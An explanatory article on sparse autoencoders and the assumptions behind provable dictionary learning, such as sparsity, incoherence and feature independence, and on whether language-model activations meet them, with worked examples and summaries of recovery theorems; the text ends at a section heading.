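# Do language-model activations satisfy the assumptions of provable dictionary learning?

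## What are features, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders?

Dictionary learning represents each vector (a list of numbers) in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few directions. The directions come from a large shared set, called the dictionary, which is learned from the same data. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the idea in the 1990s for patches of natural images, and the directions they found resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Computer scientists later proved that particular algorithms find the true dictionary if the data meet certain conditions.

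Since 2023, researchers have applied the same idea to language models, using a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), in the hope of identifying what a model represents, one direction at a time. The theorems could justify that hope, but only if the numbers inside a language model meet their conditions: few features are active at once, features switch on nearly independently and about equally often, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and their coefficients are bounded in size.

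### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of d numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Most SAE work uses the residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), d is 4,096, so a text of a thousand tokens gives a thousand points in 4,096-dimensional space at each layer.

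Single coordinates of these vectors rarely mean much. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits into two claims: an activation decomposes into features that make sense independently of one another, and each feature corresponds to a direction. If the features have values x₁, x₂, … and directions a₁, a₂, …, the activation is x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + …. This sum is linear in the feature values, but the values can depend on the text in complicated ways. For example, whether a passage is in French is a complicated function of the passage, but under this hypothesis the model represents the answer by adding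 some multiple of one fixed direction. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify, or as any property that people understand, which is too narrow. They settled loosely on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and conceded that this is slightly circular. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) states the hypothesis relative to a given list of properties, which makes the formula exact but does not specify where the list comes from.

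Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, a readout along the other's direction picks up some of it. This interference seldom matters if features are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

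*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of superposition, which requires both that features overlap and that some single decoder can recover their values to a stated accuracy.

### The generative model

The theory of dictionary learning puts all this into one line:

y = Ax + noise

Here y is an activation, a vector of d numbers. A is the dictionary, a table with d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, a direction of length one. The term "atom" comes from the theoretical literature, for instance *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2013). The vector x holds m coefficients, at most k of which are nonzero. The positions of the nonzero coefficients form the support, the set of features active in y. Noise is the part of y that the atoms don't account for. Each token has its own x, but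 all tokens share the same A. In this picture, a true feature is an atom together with its coefficient.

In the case relevant to superposition, m is larger than d and k is much smaller than d. An observer sees only y. For a language model, m and k are also unknown. Even perfect data could not determine the order of the atoms, or their scale without the convention that each atom has unit length.

*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes this problem from compressed sensing, a usually easier problem in which A is given and only x is unknown. Even the easier problem shows why sparsity is necessary.

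Suppose d = 2 and m = 3, with atoms a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation y = (3, 4) equals both 5a₃ and 3a₁ + 4a₂. It also equals blends of the two, such as 1.5a₁ + 2a₂ + 2.5a₃. Infinitely many coefficient vectors fit because there are two equations and three unknowns. If we require k = 1, the only solution is 5a₃.

The same reasoning holds in any dimension. Suppose two different coefficient vectors x and x′, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same y. Then A(x − x′) = 0, and x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. In the example, the only vectors that A sends to zero are multiples of (3, 4, −5), which has three nonzero entries. With k = 1, the difference has at most two, so x and x′ cannot give the same y. With k = 2, they can. For example, (2, 1) equals both 2a₁ + a₂ and 1.25a₁ + 1.25a₃. The sparsest answer is the right one only if the activation really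 was that sparse. If features 1 and 2 had produced (3, 4) together, the sparsest answer, 5a₃, would be wrong.

When A is also unknown, a single activation doesn't reveal the atoms, because any vector could be a multiple of one atom. With many activations and k = 1, the points lie along three lines through the origin, and you can read the atoms off a plot. With k = 2, the points spread over whole regions of the plane and the lines no longer stand out. Recovery theorems cover cases between these two, in high dimensions, and give conditions on A and x under which an algorithm can still find the atoms from the data.

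### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation ŷ of the activation:

z = σ(W_enc y + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. The matching column of W_dec is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts the weights (the W's) and offsets (the b's). The function σ makes z sparse, and SAE designs differ mainly in their choice of σ.

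The early language-model SAEs, such as those of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by a constant λ, and it pushes latents towards zero. The decoder directions must keep unit length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents smaller.

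*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a TopK encoder instead, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone. A third design, JumpReLU, leaves a latent unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, with a penalty on the number of active latents. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The designer sets it directly in a TopK SAE and indirectly through λ in the other designs.

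The three atoms from before show why encoding is difficult. Suppose an SAE has three latents, uses the atoms as both encoder weights and decoder directions, and has no offsets. For y = (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4 and 5. A ReLU keeps all three, and the decoder returns (6, 8), twice the input. TopK with one latent allowed keeps only the 5 and reconstructs y exactly. An offset of −4 on every latent would make the first two zero after a ReLU, but it would also reduce the third from 5 to 1. Other encoder weights can't prevent the unwanted activations at every strength, because a₃ lies between a₁ and a₂, so any linear readout that is positive on a₃ is also positive on at least one of the others. The interference also depends on how the atoms are arranged. For three atoms 120 degrees apart with one of them active, Shi and colleagues show that the interference is negative and a plain ReLU removes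 all of it.

Classical methods avoid this trouble by solving a separate optimisation problem for each y. Bricken and colleagues preferred the cruder one-pass encoder because it scales to very large datasets (they used 8 billion activations). They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model could not access, since the model is built from similar one-pass layers.

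The number of latents is also a setting. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses an SAE with 65,536 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. For the closely related Llama-3-8B, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 131,072 latents, or 32 times d, with versions trained at L0 from 80 to 320. None of these numbers is an estimate of m or k. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents could be dead, meaning that they had not activated in 10 million tokens. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, 7% were dead.

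### Why a latent is not a true feature

Cunningham and colleagues used different symbols for the model's unknown features and the SAE's learned directions, and hoped that each feature would closely match one of the learned directions. Much of the early literature used "feature" for both. Lieberum and colleagues adopted "latent" for the learned kind to keep the two apart.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the learned ones against, and a low training loss does not show that they match. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity. Recovering a given structure is a separate goal, which researchers can check directly only on synthetic data. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, only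 one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each possible one, but it would reveal no structure.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on synthetic data built from 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all atoms were equally frequent, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the atoms. BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule across a batch of samples, was one of the three and matched 3 of the 3,200 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Plain TopK found 99.9%. The data contained no noise, so the true atoms and coefficients would have explained all the variance. That made 67% a warning sign here, but nobody knows the maximum explainable variance for language-model activations.

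Scores on real activations are no more decisive. In the same paper, SAEs with parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs that differed only in random initialization shared about 30% of their latents, which would be very unlikely if latents were simply the true features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

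The theorems' conditions are hard to test because they concern A and x, while most of the available measurements concern W_dec and z. If two latents overlap strongly, or are active together far too often, the pattern may come from the activations or from the SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE design carries implicit assumptions about how concepts are arranged, so its latents line up with concepts only where the data fit those assumptions.

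*A is for Absorption* (2024) gives a toy example of an error caused by the SAE itself. An SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. But when feature 1 occurred only if feature 0 was present, the SAE added the direction of feature 0 to the latent for feature 1, and the latent for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present. This reduces the sparsity penalty, because one latent is active instead of two, and the reconstruction is just as good. The two latents are never active together, which wrongly suggests that the features never occur together, even though feature 1 always occurs with feature 0.

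Dense latents are the opposite case. They are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and look like a failure of sparse training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect, so the density comes from the activations. The number of dense latents also depends partly on the SAE. They tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two of them to represent a single direction whose coefficient takes both signs.

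Sometimes the two causes are hard to separate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which a few huge values put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Each training run reconstructed that direction from a different set of latents, and on average 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no counterpart in another. Removing the direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised the share of the top 50 latents that two runs had in common from between 4% and 39.5%, depending on the model, to between 73% and 99.5%.

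## What do the recovery theorems assume, and why?

A language model's true atoms are unknown, so any assurance that an SAE has found them has to come from a theorem. Dictionary learning has two kinds of theorem for this. An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data, up to the order and scale of its atoms. A recovery guarantee gives conditions under which a particular algorithm finds that dictionary with a feasible number of samples and amount of time. Identifiability needs much weaker conditions, and it can hold where no known algorithm succeeds.

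### Identifiability

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, made only one assumption about the dictionary, that two different coefficient vectors with at most k nonzero entries never give the same activation. This is called the spark condition. The three atoms in the plane from the previous section satisfy it for k = 1 and violate it for k = 2. If the dictionary meets this condition and the data include enough samples from every possible support, any dictionary of m atoms that reproduces all the samples with k active atoms each is the true dictionary, up to the order and scaling of its atoms.

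The proof works by counting. Samples with the same support S span the same k-dimensional subspace as the atoms in S. A rival dictionary has only a limited number of supports, so with enough samples from S, at least k of them must also share a support in the rival dictionary. Those k samples span the subspace, so the rival atoms in their shared support must span it too. Once all the subspaces match, so do the atoms. For example, when k = 2, the plane through atoms 1 and 2 and the plane through atoms 1 and 3 meet only in the line along atom 1.

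This argument doesn't require centred coefficients or a minimum coefficient size. In the randomised versions of the theorem, the coefficients are uniform between 0 and 1. But the argument requires k + 1 samples from every support, or about 3 × 10²⁴ samples in total when m = 1,000 and k = 10. Even with that many samples, the theorem gives no practical way to find the dictionary.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data and showed that the error in the atoms grows in proportion to the noise. They also reduced the number of supports that must appear. Roughly, it is enough for each atom to be the only one shared by all the supports that contain it, and m well-chosen supports can achieve this. They still needed to limit the size of the rival dictionary to exclude the trivial solution with one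 atom per sample.

The gap between identifiability and recovery is clearest when the dictionary is square (m = d). Spielman, Wang and Wright proved in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) that about d log d random samples determine such a dictionary, even if a constant fraction of the features is active at once. But their algorithm recovers it only for k up to about √d.

If the samples are the columns of a matrix Y = AX, then row i of X lists the coefficient of feature i in every sample, and most of its entries are zero. Since A is invertible, each row of X is a linear combination of the rows of Y. Combining two rows of X gives more nonzero entries than either row has alone, because two features seldom occur in the same samples. The sparsest linear combinations of the rows of Y are therefore the rows of X.

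Searching for the sparsest mixture directly is too slow, so Spielman and colleagues minimised the sum of absolute values instead, which is a linear program. Each program uses one sample, or the sum of two, as an anchor that rules out the all-zero answer. The substitution is reliable only if the anchor has at most about d/k active features. Since it has about k active features, k² can be at most of order d. They also proved that algorithms of this style fail once k reaches the order of √(d log d), even though the dictionary can still be unique above that level.

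None of this applies directly to superposition, where m exceeds d. A then has no inverse, and linear combinations of the d rows of Y cannot produce all m rows of X.

### The conditions side by side

Two groups independently found algorithms with guarantees for m larger than d: Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, and Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*. Both algorithms cluster the samples that share an atom. The algorithm in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* instead starts from a rough dictionary and improves it by alternately estimating the coefficients with the dictionary fixed and the dictionary with the coefficients fixed. In 2015, Arora, Ge, Tengyu Ma and Moitra analysed similar schemes that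 update the dictionary by gradient steps.

Most of these theorems require incoherence, which means any two atoms have an inner product of at most μ/√d for some small μ. Random directions satisfy this with high probability. The table omits constant factors in the limits on k.

| Theorem | Dictionary | Largest k | Which features are active | Nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | invertible, m = d | √d | each independently, with probability k/d | independent, symmetric about zero, light tails |
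| Arora, Ge and Moitra, main theorem | incoherent | smaller of √d/(μ log d) and m^(2/5) | each with probability of order k/m; any three together at most a constant times as often as under independence | mean zero, size between 1 and C, independent given the support |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra, weaker class | incoherent | smaller of d^(1/4 − ε/2)/√μ and m^(1/4) | each with probability of order k/m; pairs up to d^ε times as often as under independence | size between 1 and C, any mean, may depend on one another |
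| Agarwal and colleagues | incoherent, norm of order √(m/d) | about d^(1/4) | k features chosen uniformly at random | mean zero, size between two positive constants |
| *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* | restricted isometry, norm of order √(m/d) | d^(1/6) | k features chosen uniformly at random | independent, bounded above |
| Arora and colleagues, 2015 | incoherent, norm of order √(m/d), m of order d | √d/(μ log d) | each with probability of order k/m, each pair with probability of order k²/m² | mean zero, size at least a constant, light tails, pairwise independent given the support |

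The norm of A is the most it can stretch a unit vector. It is at least √(m/d), and a norm of that order means the atoms don't cluster around a common direction. Restricted isometry means a combination of a few atoms has nearly the length it would have if those atoms were perpendicular. Incoherent dictionaries satisfy it when k is small enough.

Both alternating methods also need an initial estimate close to the true dictionary. *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* requires every initial atom to be within a distance of order 1/k² of the true atom. Arora and colleagues require a distance of order 1/log d and give a separate procedure for finding an initial estimate that close.

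The constants missing from the limits on k can be very large. In the proof of *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, each round multiplies the bound on the error by 25,050 μ₁k³/√d, where μ₁ is a constant greater than 1, and this factor must be below one half. Even with one active feature (k = 1), d would have to exceed 2.5 billion, so the theorem, read literally, applies to no existing language model. But in the paper's experiment, with d = 100, m = 200 and k = 3, the algorithm reached an error of about one in a million. The constants therefore reflect the proof more than the point where the algorithm stops working, and the limits on k are more useful for describing how k may grow with d.

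### How the clustering proof works

In dictionary learning, we could estimate either the atoms or the coefficients if we knew the other, but we start with neither. Arora, Ge and Moitra get around this by first working out which samples share an atom, without knowing what the atom is.

For example, let d = 10,000, m = 100,000 and k = 10, with all nonzero coefficients equal to +1 or −1. Let μ = 1, so that two different atoms have an inner product of at most 0.01.

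**Comparing two samples.** The inner product of two samples y and y′ expands into

⟨y, y′⟩ = Σ xₚ x′_q ⟨aₚ, a_q⟩

where p runs over the features active in y and q over those active in y′. If the samples have no feature in common, this is a sum of 100 terms, each no larger than 0.01. The signs are random, so most of the terms cancel and the total is typically 0.1 or less. If the samples share exactly one feature, that feature adds +1 or −1, because an atom's inner product with itself is 1. The algorithm therefore links two samples when their inner product is above 1/2 in absolute value.

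In general, the cancelling terms add up to about kμ/√d. Keeping this sum well below 1/2 limits k to √d/μ. Tightening the limit by a further factor of log d ensures that, with high probability, no pair of samples produces an error.

Nearly every assumption about A and the coefficients enters here, and small changes to the example show what each one prevents:

- If all coefficients were +1 and all the overlaps were +0.01, nothing would cancel. Two samples with no common feature would have an inner product of 1, just like two samples that share one. Centred coefficients with independent signs rule this out.
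- If two samples each had a coefficient of 10, on different atoms, that pair alone could contribute 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1. The upper bound C rules this out.
- If two samples shared a feature with coefficients of 0.1, it would contribute only 0.01 and the link would be missed. Hence the lower bound.
- If two atoms had an inner product of 0.8, the test would treat a sample containing one as though it contained the other. Incoherence rules this out.

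The test still misses some pairs. When two samples share two features, the features' contributions can be +1 and −1, which cancel. The proof allows missing links but requires that none be false.

The algorithm looks for clusters, each made up of all the samples that contain a particular feature i. Each sample belongs to k clusters at once. Links alone don't identify the clusters, because sample 1 may share one feature with sample 2 and a different one with sample 3. To find out whether three samples have a feature in common, the algorithm counts how many other samples are linked to all three.

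Suppose that they do share feature i. A new sample contains i with probability k/m, and it rarely contains any of the other features in the three samples, so it links to all three with probability at least k/(2m). In the example that is 50 in a million. If the three samples have no common feature, a new sample must meet them in at least two separate places. The probability is then at most

k⁶/m³ + 3k³(a + b + c)/m²

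where a, b and c are the numbers of features that each pair has in common. With one per pair, this is about 0.9 in a million, so the two cases are easy to tell apart given enough samples.

The first term stays below k/m only if k is less than about m^(2/5), which explains the second limit in the table. Testing larger groups of samples raises the exponent towards 1/2, but it takes more computation and requires conditions on the joint activity of more than three features.

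The algorithm then picks a random linked pair and collects every sample that passes the test together with that pair. If the pair shares only feature i, the collected set is the cluster for i. If the pair shares two features, the set contains both clusters, and the algorithm discards it after finding a smaller set that contains the same pair.

This step depends on which features are active together. If features i and j were always active together, no pair of samples would share only one of them, and their clusters would be identical. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) explains a similar problem with the 2015 procedure for finding a starting point, which uses the main direction of a weighted average over samples as an estimate of an atom. If a group of features usually occurs together, that direction can be the sum of the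 group's atoms rather than a single atom.

Equal frequencies matter because the algorithm uses the same threshold for every feature. It decides that three samples share a feature if at least a fraction k/(10m) of all samples are linked to all three. A feature with a frequency far below k/(10m) would not reach this threshold, and randomly chosen pairs of linked samples would seldom identify it. The theorem allows frequencies to differ by constant factors, since the threshold can be adjusted, but not by factors that grow with m.

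**Estimating the atoms.** Every sample in the cluster for feature i contains aᵢ with a coefficient of +1 or −1, while each other feature appears in only a few of them, so the samples vary most along aᵢ. In the example, the mean square along aᵢ is at least 1, and along any perpendicular direction it is at most k/m + μk/√d, or about 0.1. A singular value decomposition finds the direction of greatest variation, which is close to aᵢ. If feature j were active whenever i was, the samples would vary about as much along aⱼ, and the direction found could be a mixture of aᵢ and aⱼ.

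This estimate has an error of order μk/√d or √(k/m), whichever is larger, no matter how many samples are used. A second method removes this error. When two samples share only feature i, the sign of their inner product shows whether their coefficients on i have the same sign. The algorithm uses these signs to divide the cluster into positive and negative samples, then averages the larger group. The coefficients on the other features have mean zero, so their contributions cancel and leave a multiple of aᵢ. If the coefficients were not centred, the average contribution of the other features would be added to the estimate. For that case, the paper suggests subtracting one group's average from the other's.

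The proof needs at least on the order of (m²/k²) log m samples, which is about a billion in the example, and the algorithm compares every sample with every other. Arora, Ge and Moitra acknowledge that this may be too slow for large problems.

The main result of the 2015 analysis uses gradient updates rather than clusters. If the true coefficients were known, the reconstruction error would be a convex function of the dictionary, with a single minimum at the true dictionary. Arora and colleagues show that the gradient computed with estimated coefficients still points roughly towards that minimum if the starting dictionary is close enough to the true one. Their simplest update leaves an error of order √(k/d) in each atom, and a more elaborate update makes this error negligible.

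### Allowing features to co-occur more often

Arora, Ge and Moitra also state a second theorem, for a wider class of data. Both theorems limit the co-occurrence ratio, which is how often two features are active together divided by how often they would be if independent. The main theorem requires this ratio to stay below a constant, while the second allows it to reach d^ε. The second also allows three features to be active together up to almost d^(1/4) times as often as under independence, and it allows coefficients to have nonzero mean and to depend on one another.

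The change comes from the inner-product test. Without random signs, the k² terms may not cancel, so the proof has to assume the worst case, in which they all add up. The test is then safe only if k²μ/√d is below 1/2. In the example with d = 10,000, this allows at most 7 active features, since 49 × 0.01 = 0.49. In general, k can be at most of order d^(1/4)/√μ, and correlations lower this limit further, to d^(1/4 − ε/2)/√μ.

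For an activation with d = 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B, d^(1/4) is 8. Setting ε to 1/4 would permit co-occurrence ratios of up to 8 but lower the limit on k from 8 to less than 3, ignoring constants and taking μ = 1. The guarantee is also weaker, because the error in each atom is of order k√μ/d^(1/4 − ε/2), which at the largest permitted k is a constant that more data will not reduce. The paper only sketches the proof and presents the theorem as an illustration, not as the best possible trade-off.

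The same appendix gives a more direct condition for the clustering step. Two samples must be much less likely, by a factor of about k, to share two or more features than to share exactly one. This can hold even when some features are strongly correlated.

### Which conditions are necessary in principle?

Any method needs each feature to appear in enough samples, because data that never contain a feature provide no information about its atom. This is a much weaker requirement than equal frequency, and later theorems cover features with very unequal frequencies.

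Recovery also requires the coefficients to be sparse or otherwise non-normal. If they followed independent normal distributions with the same variance, rotating the atoms of a square dictionary would leave the distribution of the data unchanged.

Some limit on how features combine is also necessary, but the features don't have to be independent. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan studied coefficients of ±1 with otherwise arbitrary supports. They proved that the dictionary is identifiable, for k up to nearly d, if it satisfies restricted isometry and every three features occur together in at least a small fraction of the samples. They also constructed a counterexample showing that it is not enough for every two features to occur together.

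A small case shows how this can happen. Take four perpendicular atoms a₁ to a₄, and let every sample contain exactly two of them with random signs. Now consider four other directions:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/2
b₂ = (a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)/2
b₃ = (a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄)/2
b₄ = (a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄)/2

The sample a₁ + a₂ equals b₁ + b₂, and a₁ − a₂ equals b₃ + b₄. Every other sample is also a combination of exactly two of the b's with coefficients of ±1. Each dictionary has perpendicular elements, and both represent the samples equally sparsely, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. A sample with three active features would distinguish them, because the b's would need coefficients of 1/2 or 3/2 to express it. If a large dictionary contained many such blocks, each seldom active, features in the same block would co-occur far more often than under independence. The recovery theorems' bounds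 on joint activity exclude this case, but they also exclude many cases in which the dictionary is identifiable.

Incoherence is sufficient but not necessary. Even the weaker spark condition can fail without making the dictionary ambiguous. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms, where the first five are mutually perpendicular and the sixth is a rescaled copy of a₁ + a₃ + a₅. With k = 2 the spark condition fails, because a₁ + a₃ can also be written as a combination of a₅ and a₆. But if only neighbouring atoms occur together (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on round to 6 with 1), then a₁ and a₃ are never active as a pair, and the data still determine the dictionary. Ambiguity depends on whether the combinations that actually occur can be confused with one another.

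The √d limit on k comes partly from the proof methods. Shi and colleagues point out that when m is much larger than d, proofs based only on the largest overlap between atoms work only for k up to about √d, while restricted isometry can justify larger k. Arora, Ge and Moitra left extending their results to such dictionaries as a major open problem, and later algorithms handle nearly linear sparsity under further conditions. The limit may still matter in practice. Arora and colleagues remark that alternating methods do not appear to work much beyond it even in experiments.

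The conditions on coefficients are the easiest to relax. Hillar and Sommer proved uniqueness for nonnegative coefficients that can be arbitrarily close to zero. Arora, Ge and Moitra replace the lower bound of 1 with a requirement that coefficients are not too often tiny, and the singular value method does not need a mean of zero. Centring may still matter for algorithms that these proofs don't cover, since K-SVD, a widely used alternating method, performed worse in Arora, Ge and Moitra's experiments when the coefficients did not have mean zero.

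## How many features are active in one activation, and is that few enough?

Most recovery guarantees for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions require k, the number of features active in one activation, to be at most about √d. Researchers can't observe k in a language model, so they estimate it. Estimates range from under about 20 for the input vectors of small models to 200–300 for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, where √d is 48.

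### Why counting nonzero coefficients fails

We can count active features by learning a dictionary, writing each activation as a combination of its atoms, and counting the nonzero coefficients, but the result depends heavily on the researcher's choices. Noise has components in every direction, so reproducing a noisy activation exactly takes about d atoms from almost any dictionary. If we allow a small error, the count depends on how small. For example, an activation with coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.01 has two active features if we treat 0.01 as noise, and three if we don't.

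The L0 needed for a good reconstruction also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary has room for more specialised atoms, and one of these can replace several general ones. In the extreme case from the first section, an SAE with infinitely many latents needs only one at a time. The lowest L0 that still gives a good reconstruction is therefore not an estimate of k. Other quality measures don't determine k either, because some improve as L0 rises and others get worse. Gao and colleagues found that, in SAEs for GPT-2 small, a higher L0 made latents harder to explain by token patterns. But it also made known properties easier to read off from the latents, and removing a single latent affected fewer of the model's output predictions.

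Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a measure that changes smoothly with the activations and ignores their overall scale. Their first candidate, the average coefficient, is

‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖∞

where z holds the coefficients, the numerator is their sum and the denominator is the largest of them, each averaged over the data. Coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.01 give 2.01, so the doubtful third feature hardly matters. If all active features are equally strong, the result is exactly the number of active features. Their second measure, the normalized loss, is

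(‖y − Az‖² + λ‖z‖₁) / (λ‖z‖∞)

The numerator is the loss that a ReLU SAE minimises. When the reconstruction is perfect, the first term is zero and the measure equals the average coefficient. Otherwise, the unexplained part of the activation raises the measure. Deng and colleagues preferred this version because it was more stable across settings.

The paper finds the coefficients with an iterative method instead of a trained SAE. The method picks the atom with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats until the next coefficient would fall below a cutoff of λ/2. The best λ found was about a tenth of the largest coefficient. At that setting, the method leaves out features less than about a twentieth as strong as the strongest one.

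To check the measures, they built synthetic activations with d = 256 from 1,024 random directions. Active coefficients were uniform between 0 and 1, so the correct value was half the number of active features. Both measures tracked this value up to about 20 (40 active features) and then leveled off. The plain count was too high, and it failed to distinguish sparse data from vectors with random directions and widely varying lengths, which have no sparse structure. Both new measures distinguished sparse data from these vectors, from Gaussian vectors, and from vectors whose coordinates were each +1 or −1.

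With 2,048 true directions instead of 1,024, the measures were accurate up to about 32. Deng and colleagues warn that they may become less reliable when m is much larger than d, because a sum of features from a very large dictionary starts to look like Gaussian noise. In language models, m may well be much larger than d.

They then applied the normalized loss to token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, in BERT, TinyStories and GPT models. Every model's value was far below that of Gaussian vectors, and within the range where the measure had been accurate. The value rose with d, but more slowly than d. For four small BERT models, they also measured each layer on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The embeddings were the sparsest, and the number of active features rose through the middle layers and fell towards the end.

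This is good evidence that the activations are sparse in some dictionary, but the values probably understate k. An embedding represents a token without its context, so it has less to represent than an activation halfway through a large model. The measures also give weak features little weight. If one feature has a coefficient of 10 and fifty others have coefficients of 0.5, then k is 51 in the theorems, but the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest is only 3.5.

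### What the wrong L0 does to an SAE

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs at many values of L0 and looked for signs of damage in the decoder directions. In their toy models, the correct L0 equals the average number of active features, and an SAE with a different L0 learns mixtures of features.

Their smallest example has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active 40% of the time, so two are active on average, and feature 0 tends to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component along feature 0. This component was negative when feature 0 was instead negatively correlated with the others, and absent when there was no correlation.

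Mixing happens because it lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose there are two perpendicular features with coefficients of 1, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. Feature 1 is active alone in 40% of samples, both are active in 40%, and neither is active in the rest. If the latents match the features, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are active, for an average squared error of 0.4. If we tilt the first latent towards feature 2, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 slightly less well when it is active alone but captures most of the pair, and the error falls to 0.154. With one latent for feature 1 and one for the sum of both features, the error is zero, even though the second latent still mixes the two features.

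Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved a more general version for any number of perpendicular features. If some samples have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Tilting latent i slightly towards a feature j that the SAE sometimes has to leave out always reduces the error, at a rate proportional to how often this happens.

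The theorem does not quite match the experiments. According to the proof, the tilt is towards feature j if the two features ever occur together, even when they are independent or usually occur apart. In the experiments, independent features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. This is probably because the proof covers SAEs without offsets, whereas the trained ones had them. An offset can compensate for the average contribution of an omitted feature, leaving only the correlation to cause mixing.

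A larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features active at once. The SAE recovered every feature at an L0 of 11 and still learned many of them correctly at 18, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 5, this wrong dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the true one. Many SAE papers compare designs this way, by plotting reconstruction error against L0.

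Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that raising it later doesn't fully correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong.

### Estimating k from the decoder

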